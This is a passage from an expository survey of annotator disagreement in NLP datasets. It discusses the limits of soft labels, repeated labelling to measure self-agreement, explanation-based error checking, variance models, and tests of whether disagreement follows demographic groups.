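If people's answers to different items were unrelated, multiplying the vote shares would recover the whole joint distribution, and soft labels would lose nothing. So the objection matters in practice only if real answers are linked.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that an annotator's judgements of different items are often related, because people bring the same values and experience to every item. They criticise majority voting for treating these judgements as independent. They also describe how this can produce inconsistent labels when two sentences contain the same phrase, but most of the first sentence's annotators find it offensive and most of the second sentence's annotators don't. The majority labels then contradict each other, although every annotator may have been consistent. Soft labels have the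 same weakness, since if ⅔ of annotators find the first sentence offensive and ⅓ find the second offensive, the difference could come from the annotators rather than the wording.

Survey data show that people's opinions on different questions can be linked. Wu and Xiao compared Americans who called the economic system fair with those who called it unfair. The odds of giving a particular answer about corporate profits differed between the two groups by a factor of 6.7. For views on labour unions, the factor was 2.8. The researchers selected these cases, so the figures don't show how strong such links usually are. But in these cases, multiplying the shares of people who hold each opinion would give the wrong share for those who hold both.

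A model trained on one answer at a time can reproduce the marginals but miss these links. Huang, Li and Shao (2026) tested this in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, using questions about teachers' confidence in their own abilities from an international survey. They trained one version of a language model on individual answers and some background about each teacher. They also built a system of two models, where one learned the share of each answer and the other learned from complete questionnaires. The system reweighted the questionnaires to match the predicted shares. The table gives results for countries outside the training data. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely a person's answers to related questions go together, and usually lies between 0 and 1.

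| Error, lower is better | Trained on separate answers | Trained on complete questionnaires too |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shares for each question (JSD) | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Combinations of answers (JSD) | 0.150 | 0.013 |
| Cronbach's alpha (average error) | 0.772 | 0.003 |

The two methods predict the individual questions equally well. The first draws each answer separately, so any link between a simulated teacher's answers must come from the background information, which evidently contained little that distinguishes confident teachers from others. Training on separate answers has the same target as training on soft labels, as shown earlier for single votes, so soft labels wouldn't solve this problem.

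*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) found a related mismatch using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. It compared an existing model fine-tuned on posts by members of particular demographic groups with a model prompted to answer as a member of each group. The fine-tuned model came closer to the groups' answer shares, but the prompted one reproduced correlations between questions slightly better. Neither matched the human correlations well. However, the paper calculated these correlations from the average answers of ten groups, so they show whether groups such as liberals and Germans differ in the right ways, not whether individuals combine opinions realistically. Separate vote shares for each group would be enough to compare the groups in this way.

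Annotator identifiers can link answers to different items only if the same person labels more than one item. In the Gab Hate Corpus, one of the datasets that Davani and colleagues use, 18 people labelled 27,665 social media posts, with about three people per post. Two randomly chosen posts have on average only about 0.8 annotators in common, far too few to estimate how answers to those two posts are related. But two randomly chosen annotators have judged about 600 of the same posts, which is enough to compare their judgement in general. Researchers who want to study perspectives should therefore make sure that their annotators label overlapping sets of items.

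### Lost connections within one item

When annotators can choose several labels, a soft label can lose connections between choices even within a single item. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli examine three collections of emotion labels and distinguish marginal from relational disagreement. Vote shares preserve how often people chose each label (marginal disagreement), but not which labels people chose together, who chose them or how each person tends to respond (relational disagreement).

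They illustrate this with three possible records for one passage. In each case, two annotators choose fear and one chooses anticipation.

| Annotator | Emotions together | Competing readings | Missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | fear and anticipation | fear | fear and anticipation |
| A2 | fear | fear | fear |
| A3 | no emotion | anticipation | blank |
| Share for fear | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ if blank means no, otherwise 1 |
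| Share for anticipation | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ if blank means no, otherwise ½ |

In the first record, one reader finds both fear and anticipation in the passage. In the second, each reader finds only one of the two. The bounds on overlap between two items also apply to two emotions. With shares of ⅔ and ⅓, the proportion of readers who chose both can be anywhere from zero to ⅓. It is ⅓ in the first record and zero in the second. Majority voting returns only fear for all three records.

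The contrast appears in annotations of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, which three research assistants labelled in 1,677 short passages. When annotator A1 chose fear, A3 chose anticipation 1.52 times as often as usual. Yet each annotator chose both emotions for the same passage less often than chance would predict, at 0.88 times the expected rate for A1 and 0.80 for A3. This suggests that fear and anticipation were often competing readings. However, the pattern between annotators didn't hold in reverse, since A3 chose fear slightly less often than usual when A1 chose anticipation. Anger and disgust, by contrast, tended to occur together both within each annotator's answers and across the two annotators, so the annotators often seem to have found both in the same passage.

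A fixed list of emotions can also hide differences between annotators. For one passage, annotator A1 chose anticipation and fear, while A3 left the first field blank and wrote in "pessimism". In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) calculated soft labels over eight fixed emotions. They removed written-in answers and rescaled the rest, which they acknowledge can make annotators appear to agree more than they did.

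### How individual raters draw boundaries

The novel has too few annotators to show whether A3 draws different boundaries between emotions or just chooses more labels. Öhman and colleagues therefore turned to GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled using 27 emotions and a neutral option. It contains 211,225 judgements from 82 raters and keeps an identifier for each rater.

They first compared how many labels each rater chose with how many other raters chose for the same comments. Among 76 raters with at least 100 comparisons, the middle half were within roughly 0.12 labels per comment of their co-raters. At the extremes, one rater chose on average 0.24 fewer labels than co-raters and another chose 1.94 more. Excluding that second rater, the maximum was 0.71 more. Because raters were compared only on comments they shared, differences in comment difficulty don't explain these gaps.

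The researchers then looked at six pairs of neighbouring emotions, such as anger and annoyance or sadness and grief. They measured how often each rater's labels for a pair occurred together compared with other raters' judgements of the same comments, adjusting for how many labels the rater used overall. Some raters merged one pair more than expected but kept another apart, so a general tendency to choose many or few labels doesn't explain all the differences.

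These results are weaker evidence for lasting perspectives than they may appear. Chance would produce some variation between raters on each pair, especially for emotions they seldom chose. Öhman and colleagues warn against treating the differences as stable personality traits, since the analysis is observational and nobody relabelled the comments in a different order. The analysis does show that the same vote share for annoyance may come from raters who use the word differently. Researchers couldn't investigate this without rater identifiers.

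The third collection, English texts from the BRIGHTER dataset, has ratings from 0 to 3 for each of six emotions. Öhman and colleagues use it to separate disagreement about whether an emotion is present from disagreement about its strength. Disagreement about presence varied widely, with an average entropy of 0.22 for anger and 0.46 for fear or anxiety, while disagreement about strength was similar for all six emotions. They overstate the problem when they argue that a distribution over ratings doesn't by itself identify which kind of disagreement lies behind it. A soft label over all four ratings is enough to calculate both measures, because the share of zeros shows how many people found the emotion absent and the other shares show how strongly the rest rated it. The distinction is lost only when the ratings are reduced to an average or a yes-or-no share.

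In BRIGHTER, raters found happiness and social warmth in the same text 2.5 times as often as they would if the two were unrelated, but found anger and happiness together only a fifth as often. A separate distribution for each emotion loses both connections.

### Missing answers that look like dissent

A soft label can also contain disagreement that nobody expressed. One of the novel's three annotators, A2, named an emotion in only 184 of the 1,677 passages. If blanks count as votes against every emotion, no emotion can have a share above ⅔ in the other 89% of passages, even where A1 and A3 agree completely.

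The effect on measured agreement was large. Öhman and colleagues compared annotators' labels with an F1 score, which is 1 when they match exactly. The score for A1 and A2 was 0.08 over the whole book, but 0.39 over the 184 passages in which A2 had named an emotion. But we can't treat 0.39 as the corrected figure, because A1 and A3 also agreed better on those passages (0.49, compared with 0.38 overall). A2 may have named emotions mainly in the clearer passages.

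GoEmotions avoids some of this confusion by letting raters mark a comment as very unclear. They did so in 1.6% of judgements, but individual raters' rates ranged from zero to about 12.6%. Counting these responses as votes against all the emotions would make a comment's soft label depend partly on how willing its raters were to admit uncertainty.

Soft labels can distinguish a missing answer from a negative one if the dataset builder counts blanks separately, like the skipped questions discussed earlier. But they cannot preserve the connections between labels, so the record with two competing readings still has the same vote shares as the one in which a reader found both emotions.

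### When the pool's average is enough

A defender of soft labels can accept all of this and reply that many applications never need to track individual annotators across items. If only the pool's average opinion on each item matters, two pools with the same vote shares are interchangeable, no matter who cast the votes.

To make this precise, suppose that a decision about item i has a cost f<sub>i</sub>(k) for each person who would give that item label k. The total cost per person, averaged over the pool, is

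Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>ik</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(k)

where p<sub>ik</sub> is the share choosing label k on item i. Nothing else about the joint distribution enters the formula. For example, let removing a comment cost 1 for each person who finds it inoffensive, and keeping it cost 2 for each person it offends. If 40% find the comment offensive, removing it costs 0.6 per person and keeping it costs 0.8. The moderator should remove it, although most people don't find it offensive. A hard label would hide the reason for this decision, but knowing who the 40% are wouldn't change it.

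The formula fails when the harm from one decision depends on other decisions affecting the same person. Suppose users leave a website after three decisions they disagree with. In the earlier example, the moderator who removed all three comments would lose half the users in the two-camp pool but only an eighth of the coin-flippers.

| Use | Are vote shares enough? |
|---|---|
| Predicting how a similar pool will split on a new item | Yes |
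| Sending the most contested items to human reviewers | Yes |
| Making one decision per item at the lowest average cost | Yes |
| Estimating the average rate of offensive comments | Yes, but not always its margin of error |
| Reweighting the votes to match a different population | No, unless each group has its own shares |
| Predicting a particular person's label | No |
| Finding people whom a policy repeatedly overrules | No |

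Annotators usually label more than one item, which can affect the margin of error. Suppose ten people from the two-camp pool answer all three items. Each person's three answers are always the same, so the standard error of their average yes rate is 0.16. For ten coin-flippers it is 0.09. Someone who has only soft labels and treats the 30 votes as independent will get 0.09 in both cases. Their estimate of the average is sound, but they may be much too confident in it.

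For the uses that meet the condition, the training experiments described earlier favour soft labels over majority labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* recommends training on vote distributions by default for contested judgements, including safety, toxicity, politeness and preference. That default is reasonable when a single system serves everyone according to the pool's average opinion. But the type of task doesn't determine whether vote shares are enough. A website with one toxicity threshold for all its users can use vote shares, while one that offers each user a personal filter needs data on which judgements tend to come from the same person.

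## Testing whether disagreement comes from hard items, mistakes or stable individual differences

A soft label of (0.5, 0.5) may come from people with settled but opposite views or from people who can't decide. Telling these cases apart requires extra data, and the cheapest way to get it is to have the same person label the same item again. Asking people to explain their labels in writing costs more but can reveal mistakes. With enough overlapping labels, a statistical model can also estimate how much of the disagreement in a whole dataset comes from items, people and occasions.

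### Showing people the same items again

Suppose four annotators judge two comments, then judge them again two weeks later.

| Annotator | Comment X, round 1 | Comment X, round 2 | Comment Y, round 1 | Comment Y, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | offensive | offensive | offensive | not offensive |
| A2 | offensive | offensive | offensive | offensive |
| A3 | not offensive | not offensive | not offensive | offensive |
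| A4 | not offensive | not offensive | not offensive | not offensive |
| **Soft label** | **0.5, 0.5** | **0.5, 0.5** | **0.5, 0.5** | **0.5, 0.5** |
| Same answer both times | | 4 of 4 | | 2 of 4 |

On comment X, everyone repeated their answer, so the split comes from stable differences between people. On comment Y, only half did, as we would expect from coin flips. A dataset builder should keep annotator identifiers for disagreements like the one on X, because the same people may also differ on other items. For Y, it makes more sense to look for missing context or unclear instructions. A real test needs more people, since four people flipping coins would all repeat their answers one time in 16.

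To measure this across a pool, suppose that each annotator has some probability θ of calling the comment offensive on any occasion, and that these probabilities average p. The chance that two different people agree is

B = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

and the chance that one person gives the same answer twice is

S = 1 − 2p(1 − p) + 2 Var(θ)

If everyone has the same θ, people agree with themselves no more often than with others. A single vote has variance p(1 − p), as before, so the share of that variance due to stable differences between people is

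Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)) = (S − B) / (1 − B)

The share is 1 if everyone in the pool behaves as they do on comment X, and 0 if everyone flips a coin. The formula assumes that people don't remember their first answers and haven't permanently changed their minds.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, collected the necessary data for four tasks. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items per task and relabelled them after two weeks. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to their averages.

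| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement with oneself | Share due to stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

In a study by Abercrombie and colleagues, workers changed their own answers about a quarter of the time, and this inconsistency explains most of the disagreement on the items they labelled. There was less sign of stable differences between workers in labelling offensive language, which many researchers consider especially subjective, than in judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is supposedly objective. But the items aren't typical, because they were chosen for having divided earlier annotators.

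A modest rate of slips can make people change many of their answers when they are asked the same questions again. If everyone has a usual answer to each yes-or-no question and departs from it 15% of the time, their two answers will differ in about 26% of cases (2 × 0.15 × 0.85).

Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed using the two kinds of agreement to diagnose individual items. If people agree with themselves but not with each other, the item is probably subjective. If they agree neither with themselves nor with each other, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation is poor. By this rule, 14.5% of the items were subjective and 36.5% ambiguous. As a check, two researchers marked the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their judgements were not significantly related to the agreement scores.

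This was a weak check, because the researchers often disagreed with each other. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks. The self-agreement rate for one item, estimated from sixteen people, also has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so repeats on this scale are more useful for comparing tasks than for diagnosing single items.

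Some annotators change their answers much more often than others. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 people labelled 96 texts for hate speech twice, at least two weeks apart. Self-agreement again averaged about 75%, but it ranged from 20% to 92%. Careless clicking can't easily explain the lowest score, since random answers to a yes-or-no question match at least half the time, so that person may have confused the two labels in one round. The majority label stayed the same for 88% of the texts, so a pooled label can be fairly reproducible even when individual votes are not.

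Expertise doesn't guarantee stable labels either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each with one of seven functions, repeating the exercise over several months. The boundaries were fairly stable (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were not (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had designed the scheme.

In some tasks, annotators may disagree with each other but stay consistent in their own ratings. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Different annotators agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning (alpha 0.33), but when annotators repeated a rating, it was always within one point of their original. This points towards stable individual differences, but one point is a generous margin, so a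 fair comparison would also count how often different annotators come within one point of each other.

### Choosing items and timing

Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers reporting self-agreement in an archive of more than 80,000, and most of the 56 collected the repeats in the same session, when people may remember their answers. Two earlier studies had found that consistency fell as the interval grew. The hate speech annotators showed no further decline after two weeks, so two weeks is a reasonable minimum gap between repeats. Practitioners also rarely check self-agreement, according to interviews in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026).

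Repeating only the most contested items can make disagreement look more temporary than it is. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again, including 220 where one annotator's first rating had differed from the average of the other two by more than 50 points. In the first round, no two annotators' ratings of the 250 texts had a correlation above 0.25. In the second, the two annotators' ratings correlated at 0.68, higher than either person's correlation with their own earlier ratings (0.58 and 0.42).

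Some of this improvement was bound to happen through regression to the mean. The texts with the largest gaps include some whose ratings were far apart partly by chance, and those gaps will probably shrink when the texts are rated again. A dataset builder can avoid this by repeating a random sample of items or by using other people's votes to choose them. The order of the items should also change, since one annotator suspected that rating several subjective texts in a row had made the next one seem more objective.

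Asking annotators to label the same item again doesn't by itself distinguish an ambiguous item from a careless annotator, because both lead to changed answers. Comparing across items and annotators helps, since careless annotators also change their answers on easy items, while an ambiguous item makes many people change theirs. Someone who clicks "offensive" every time is perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't prove quality. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that scores annotators on a weighted mix of agreement with themselves and agreement with others. Scoring agreement with others penalises people who consistently hold a minority view. A project that wants to keep their labels should put most of the weight on self-agreement and use test items with obvious answers to catch careless clicking.

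### Asking for explanations and checking them

People can also repeat a mistake consistently, for example because they misunderstood the instructions. Asking for their reasons can expose this. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used explanations to separate errors from human label variation in 500 items from ChaosNLI. Four annotators decided whether one sentence makes another true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). They could choose several labels but had to explain each in one sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations.

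At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, with the names removed. They made 7,732 judgements about whether an explanation made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who chose it approved their own explanation. The table counts each label once per item, however many people chose it.

| | Labels | Labels per item | Agreement (alpha) |
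|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Approved by someone who chose the label | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Approved by at least two of the other three annotators | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. One label for each of the 500 items would leave 378 extra labels as the variation, so errors account for at most about a third of it. Annotators withdrew 25% of the contradiction labels and 20% of the entailment labels, but only 6% of the neutral ones. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also describe 188 items as containing self-identified errors. Since only 129 labels meet their definition, the 188 presumably include every item with at least one explanation that its author rejected.

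Whether a label counts as an error can depend on who checks it. In one item, annotators judged whether newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5, given that they might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents and not dollars, then rejected that explanation in the second round. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label is an error under the paper's definition but would pass a check by the other annotators.

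Self-checking can also count a sincere reading as an error. The annotators read everyone else's explanations alongside their own, so they may have rejected a label because another annotator persuaded them, not because they had made a mistake. A stricter design would have people review their own explanations before seeing anyone else's.

The procedure is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item. Treating rare labels as mistakes would take less time, but it works poorly. When labels were ranked by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, only 42 of the top 100 were errors. The top 100 contained 35 errors when the ranking used ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item, and 47 when it used the other annotators' judgements. Deleting rare labels would therefore remove more valid labels than errors.

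Language models may reduce the human work needed to check labels. Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most suspicious when given the explanations, 46 were errors. *EVADE* (2025) uses models to write the explanations as well as validate them. This can test whether a label is defensible, but not whether the annotator who chose it still agrees with it.

### Sorting disagreements by reason

Explanations can also help researchers classify the reasons for valid disagreement. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) identifies ten categories in three broad classes, which roughly match the data, task and annotator factors described earlier. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) classifies reasons for disagreement about offensive tweets, including subjectivity, sloppiness and missing context. *From Dissonance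 to Insights* (2023) adapts such schemes to legal cases and notes that their broad classes overlap, while the finer categories depend on the task. A dataset builder can reuse the broad classes but will probably need to write new subcategories.

These classifications depend on who supplies the reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) applied a similar scheme to explanations that annotators wrote while labelling. The resulting categories agreed only weakly with those Jiang and de Marneffe had assigned as linguists (alpha 0.30). In about 13% of the data, annotators chose the same label but understood the text differently, so even a unanimous soft label can hide different readings.

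In the same project, annotators could choose several labels but chose only one in 83% of responses. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) concludes that much of the variation comes from differences between people rather than from each person's uncertainty. Abercrombie and colleagues' results suggest caution about this conclusion, because someone can give a clear answer and then a different one two weeks later.

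Annotators can also classify their own disagreements, as they did for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context. Depending on the question, their original answers matched exactly on 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and identified different but compatible answers, for each question at least 72% of comments had no real disagreement. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and annotators usually recognised the other reading as valid. Allowing several answers from the start might have prevented some of the apparent disagreement.

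### Splitting the variance

To compare these sources across a whole dataset, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t as

Y<sub>ijt</sub> ~ f(μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>, β<sub>j</sub>, ρ<sub>i</sub>, σ<sub>ijt</sub>)

Here μ<sub>j</sub> is the pool's shared interpretation of the item, and f turns the terms into a probability for each label.

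| Term | Source of variation | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| β<sub>j</sub> (item) | The item is hard for everyone | Several annotators per item |
| ρ<sub>i</sub> (annotator) | A person has a general habit, such as missing sarcasm | Many items per annotator |
| δ<sub>ij</sub> (interpretation) | A person has a settled reading of this item | Repeated labels from the same person |
| σ<sub>ijt</sub> (occasion) | The person was tired or distracted this time | Repeated labels from the same person |

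VariErr's annotators judged explanations in the second round instead of labelling the items again, so the data can't fully separate stable interpretations from one-off mistakes. Chew and colleagues therefore fitted simpler models to VariErr, using two definitions of an error.

In one model, an error is a label that differs from the consensus, which is the label with the most approvals in the second round. In the other, it is a label whose explanation the same annotator later rejected. The models estimate variances on the log-odds scale, so the table also shows them as ranges of error rates, from one standard deviation below average to one above.

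| | Departing from the consensus | Rejecting one's own explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Item variance | 0.55 | about 0 |
| Annotator variance | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| Error rate for a typical item and annotator | 18% | 7% |
| Range across items | 10% to 32% | 7% to 8% |
| Range across annotators | 14% to 23% | 2% to 21% |

In the same annotations, errors can thus seem to come mainly from the items or mainly from the annotators, depending on how error is defined. The definitions themselves largely produce this difference. If each person chooses one label, nobody can depart from the consensus on a unanimous item, but at least two of the four annotators must depart from it on an evenly split item. This produces item variance even if the annotators split because they have settled views, as on comment X.

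How often annotators reject their own explanations doesn't measure differences of opinion either. If the annotators of comment X always stood by their reasons, none of their labels would count as errors under this definition, however much they disagreed. The variance of 1.41 shows that some annotators withdrew their labels much more often than others. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement reflects stable annotator tendencies, but the variance could also reflect differences in carelessness or willingness to admit a mistake.

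The consensus model also includes an occasion term, with a variance of 0.05. Its two "occasions" are two ways of scoring the same annotation, one based on the label alone and the other on both the label and the explanation, so the term doesn't measure whether people change their judgments over time.

Ambiguity has opposite effects under the two definitions. On ambiguous items, the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high, but the odds of rejecting one's own explanation were about a third lower. The first result nearly follows from how ambiguity is defined, since Chew and colleagues call an item ambiguous if annotators accepted more than one label for it. The second result suggests people can be comfortable with their own reading of an item that divides the group.

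### Who accepts whose explanations

Chew and colleagues' third model, which uses neither definition of error, predicts whether a judge will accept an explanation. It has separate terms for the judge, the item, the labeller who wrote the explanation, and each pairing of labeller and judge.

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Labeller–judge combination | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

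Judges differed most in how strict they were. A judge one standard deviation more lenient than average would accept a typical explanation about 97% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation stricter than average about 77% of the time. Who wrote the explanation made almost no difference. Some items were also much harder to explain convincingly than others.

The combination term comes closest to measuring shared perspectives, because it shows whether some people accept each other's reasoning more than their general strictness would predict. But it is small, and in four of the 16 combinations, people judged their own explanations. If people generally prefer their own reasoning, this variance would increase even if no two annotators thought alike.

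Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared truth, though their own criterion doesn't clearly support this. Under that criterion, individual truths should make the labeller and combination variances much larger than the item variance, but here they are much smaller. The large judge variance does show stable differences, mostly in strictness. They acknowledge that the combination effects could come from shared habits or differences in expertise, and call the results evidence towards human label variation, not proof of it.

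If such an analysis finds mostly item variance, they recommend clarifying the items and instructions. If it finds mostly differences between annotators, they recommend preserving the disagreement and collecting repeated labels. VariErr's mixed results support doing some of each.

### What a few annotators can support

All three models estimate annotator variance from the same four people. Even if we knew each person's tendency exactly and the tendencies followed a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a variance based on four values would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it, or roughly 0.45 to 20 for the estimate of 1.41. If they labelled thousands more items, we would know these four people's tendencies more precisely but learn little about how much annotators in general differ.

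Stable differences between annotators can be detected even in a group of four. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of the four VariErr annotators had produced a label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time with one annotation and 96% with the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of this accuracy comes from writing style, since one annotator wrote longer explanations and another used more words like "may". But style isn't the only stable difference, because the annotators also differed in how often they chose each label.

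*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows how much a small panel can affect a dataset's conclusions. Three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight AI systems matched the emotions of 290 sentences. Their average ratings on a five-point scale were 2.9, 4.4 and 3.3. Annotators accounted for 29% of the variance in the random effects, sentences for 7%, and combinations of sentence and annotator for 23%. Another 33% was residual variation, which may include annotators' inconsistency with themselves. The study couldn't measure that separately because nobody rated the same output twice.

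Removing one annotator changed the top-ranked system in two of three cases. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would need 27 annotators rating the same 290 sentences, and that no number of sentences would be enough with only three annotators. More annotators are also needed to learn whether differences between annotators follow social groups, since three or four people can't represent a group's range of views.

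## Testing whether stable differences follow social groups

If stable differences between annotators follow social groups, a dataset builder can keep a separate soft label for each group and delete the annotator identifiers. Otherwise, a group's soft label combines the votes of people who disagree with each other, just as the pooled label does. To establish that the differences follow groups, researchers need to show that groups differ by more than chance and that knowing a person's group helps predict that person's votes.

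### A model with items, people and groups

A simple model for the rating that annotator i gives item j is

Y<sub>ij</sub> = b<sub>j</sub> + a<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>g(i)</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here b<sub>j</sub> is the item's usual rating, γ<sub>g(i)</sub> is the effect of the annotator's group, and a<sub>i</sub> is how far the annotator's ratings tend to lie above or below the group's. The last term covers everything else. The test is whether the γ values differ by more than the variation between individuals would produce.

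Leaving out a<sub>i</sub> makes chance differences look real, because the model then treats all of one person's ratings as independent, the error described earlier for the two-camp pool. If one group happens to include a few very strict raters, it will look stricter on comment after comment. Let ρ be the share of the variance between annotators once the model has accounted for items, and m the number of items per person. The correct standard error of a group difference is then larger by a factor of

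√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 50 and ρ = 0.25, the factor is 3.6. A difference that seemed to be six standard errors from zero is only 1.6 standard errors away and no longer significant.

Researchers can also test whether knowing an annotator's group improves predictions of their votes, first on new items for people in the training data, then for people the model has never seen. A familiar annotator's past votes already provide most of the information that group membership could, so group membership may seem useless even if groups differ. A new annotator has no past votes, so group membership should help if members judge alike.

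### The ecological fallacy

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups judge the same ten comments. Everyone objects to the two worst, and some people also object to five others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who call two comments offensive | 80 | 95 |
| People who call seven comments offensive | 20 | 5 |
| Average number called offensive | 3.0 | 2.25 |

A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Yet most members of both groups vote identically, and the most likely number of comments for anyone in either group to call offensive is two. Group membership explains only 5% of the variance in that number. Concluding that a particular member of A is stricter than a particular member of B would be an ecological fallacy, treating a fact about group averages as a fact about individuals. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) applies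 this warning to models of annotators.

The same example shows why a significant group effect may be of little use for prediction. The effect can still matter for policy, since a stricter filter would suit four times as many people in A as in B.

### Offensive comments and polite emails

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) built POPQUORN to test for group differences across several tasks. They recruited 1,484 people from samples matched to the US population by sex, age and race. For the offensiveness task, 262 of them each rated about 50 Reddit comments on a five-point scale, so each comment received 8.7 ratings on average.

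The regression included a term for each item but none for each annotator. Black participants rated the same comment 0.18 points more offensive than Asian participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated it 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the analysis with and without annotator effects. The table gives differences in rating points, with standard errors in brackets.

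| Comparison | Item effects only | Item and annotator effects |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | +0.18 (0.04) | +0.19 (0.16) |
| Hispanic or Latino and Asian annotators | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |
| White and Asian annotators | −0.11 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.13) |
| Women and men | −0.02 (0.02) | −0.01 (0.07) |

The estimates barely moved, but the standard errors grew by a factor of about 3.6 and no demographic effect remained significant. The formula above then implies that roughly a quarter of the variance left after accounting for items lies between annotators. The groups may still differ. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between Black and Asian annotators runs from −0.13 to 0.50, so it includes both no difference and half a point on a five-point scale.

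Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the original scores for the same comments. White annotators' averages correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian annotators' averages at about 0.4. They concluded that White people had probably produced most of the original scores. But a difference in the number of raters per group could explain this gap by itself. A sample matched to the US population might include six ratings per comment from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. If an average of six ratings correlates at 0.66 with an outside score, one of those ratings alone would correlate at only about 0.42, given this dataset's level of agreement (alpha 0.29).

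The evidence is stronger for politeness, which 506 people rated in 3,718 emails. Participants with a college degree rated the same email 0.145 points less polite than those with only a high school education, and people aged 50 to 54 rated it 0.31 points more polite than the youngest group. This regression also lacked annotator effects. If adding them increased the standard errors by the same factor of 3.6, the education and age differences would still be significant, at 2.6 and 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the difference between Black and Asian participants, at 1.7, would not. The true factor depends on how much individuals differ in judging politeness, so confirming this would require rerunning the model with annotator effects.

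Group differences can also reflect accuracy rather than opinion. In POPQUORN's reading comprehension task, participants with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher on F1 than those with a high school education. These questions have correct answers, so keeping a separate label for each education level would make no sense.

### Predicting votes on new comments and from new people

Kumar and others (2021) collected a much larger dataset, in which 17,280 people rated the toxicity of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with about five ratings per comment. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that in this dataset LGBTQ+ raters were more likely to call a comment toxic, and people who often saw others targeted online were less likely to. Maurer and colleagues note that the analysis behind these findings did not include effects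 for individual annotators or items.

Orlikowski and colleagues used 111,780 of these ratings, from 5,002 people, to test whether knowing annotators' group membership improves predictions of their individual ratings. Their baseline was a neural network with a shared text encoder and a separate output layer for each annotator. They added a layer for each gender, age, education or sexual orientation group. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random, which kept the extra layers but removed any connection to real groups.

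The real groups did not perform significantly better than either the baseline or the random groups. For women, the F1 scores were 62.2 with no group layer, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. For men, they were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The result is inconclusive for the 23 non-binary annotators, for whom F1 scores varied by six or seven points between runs.

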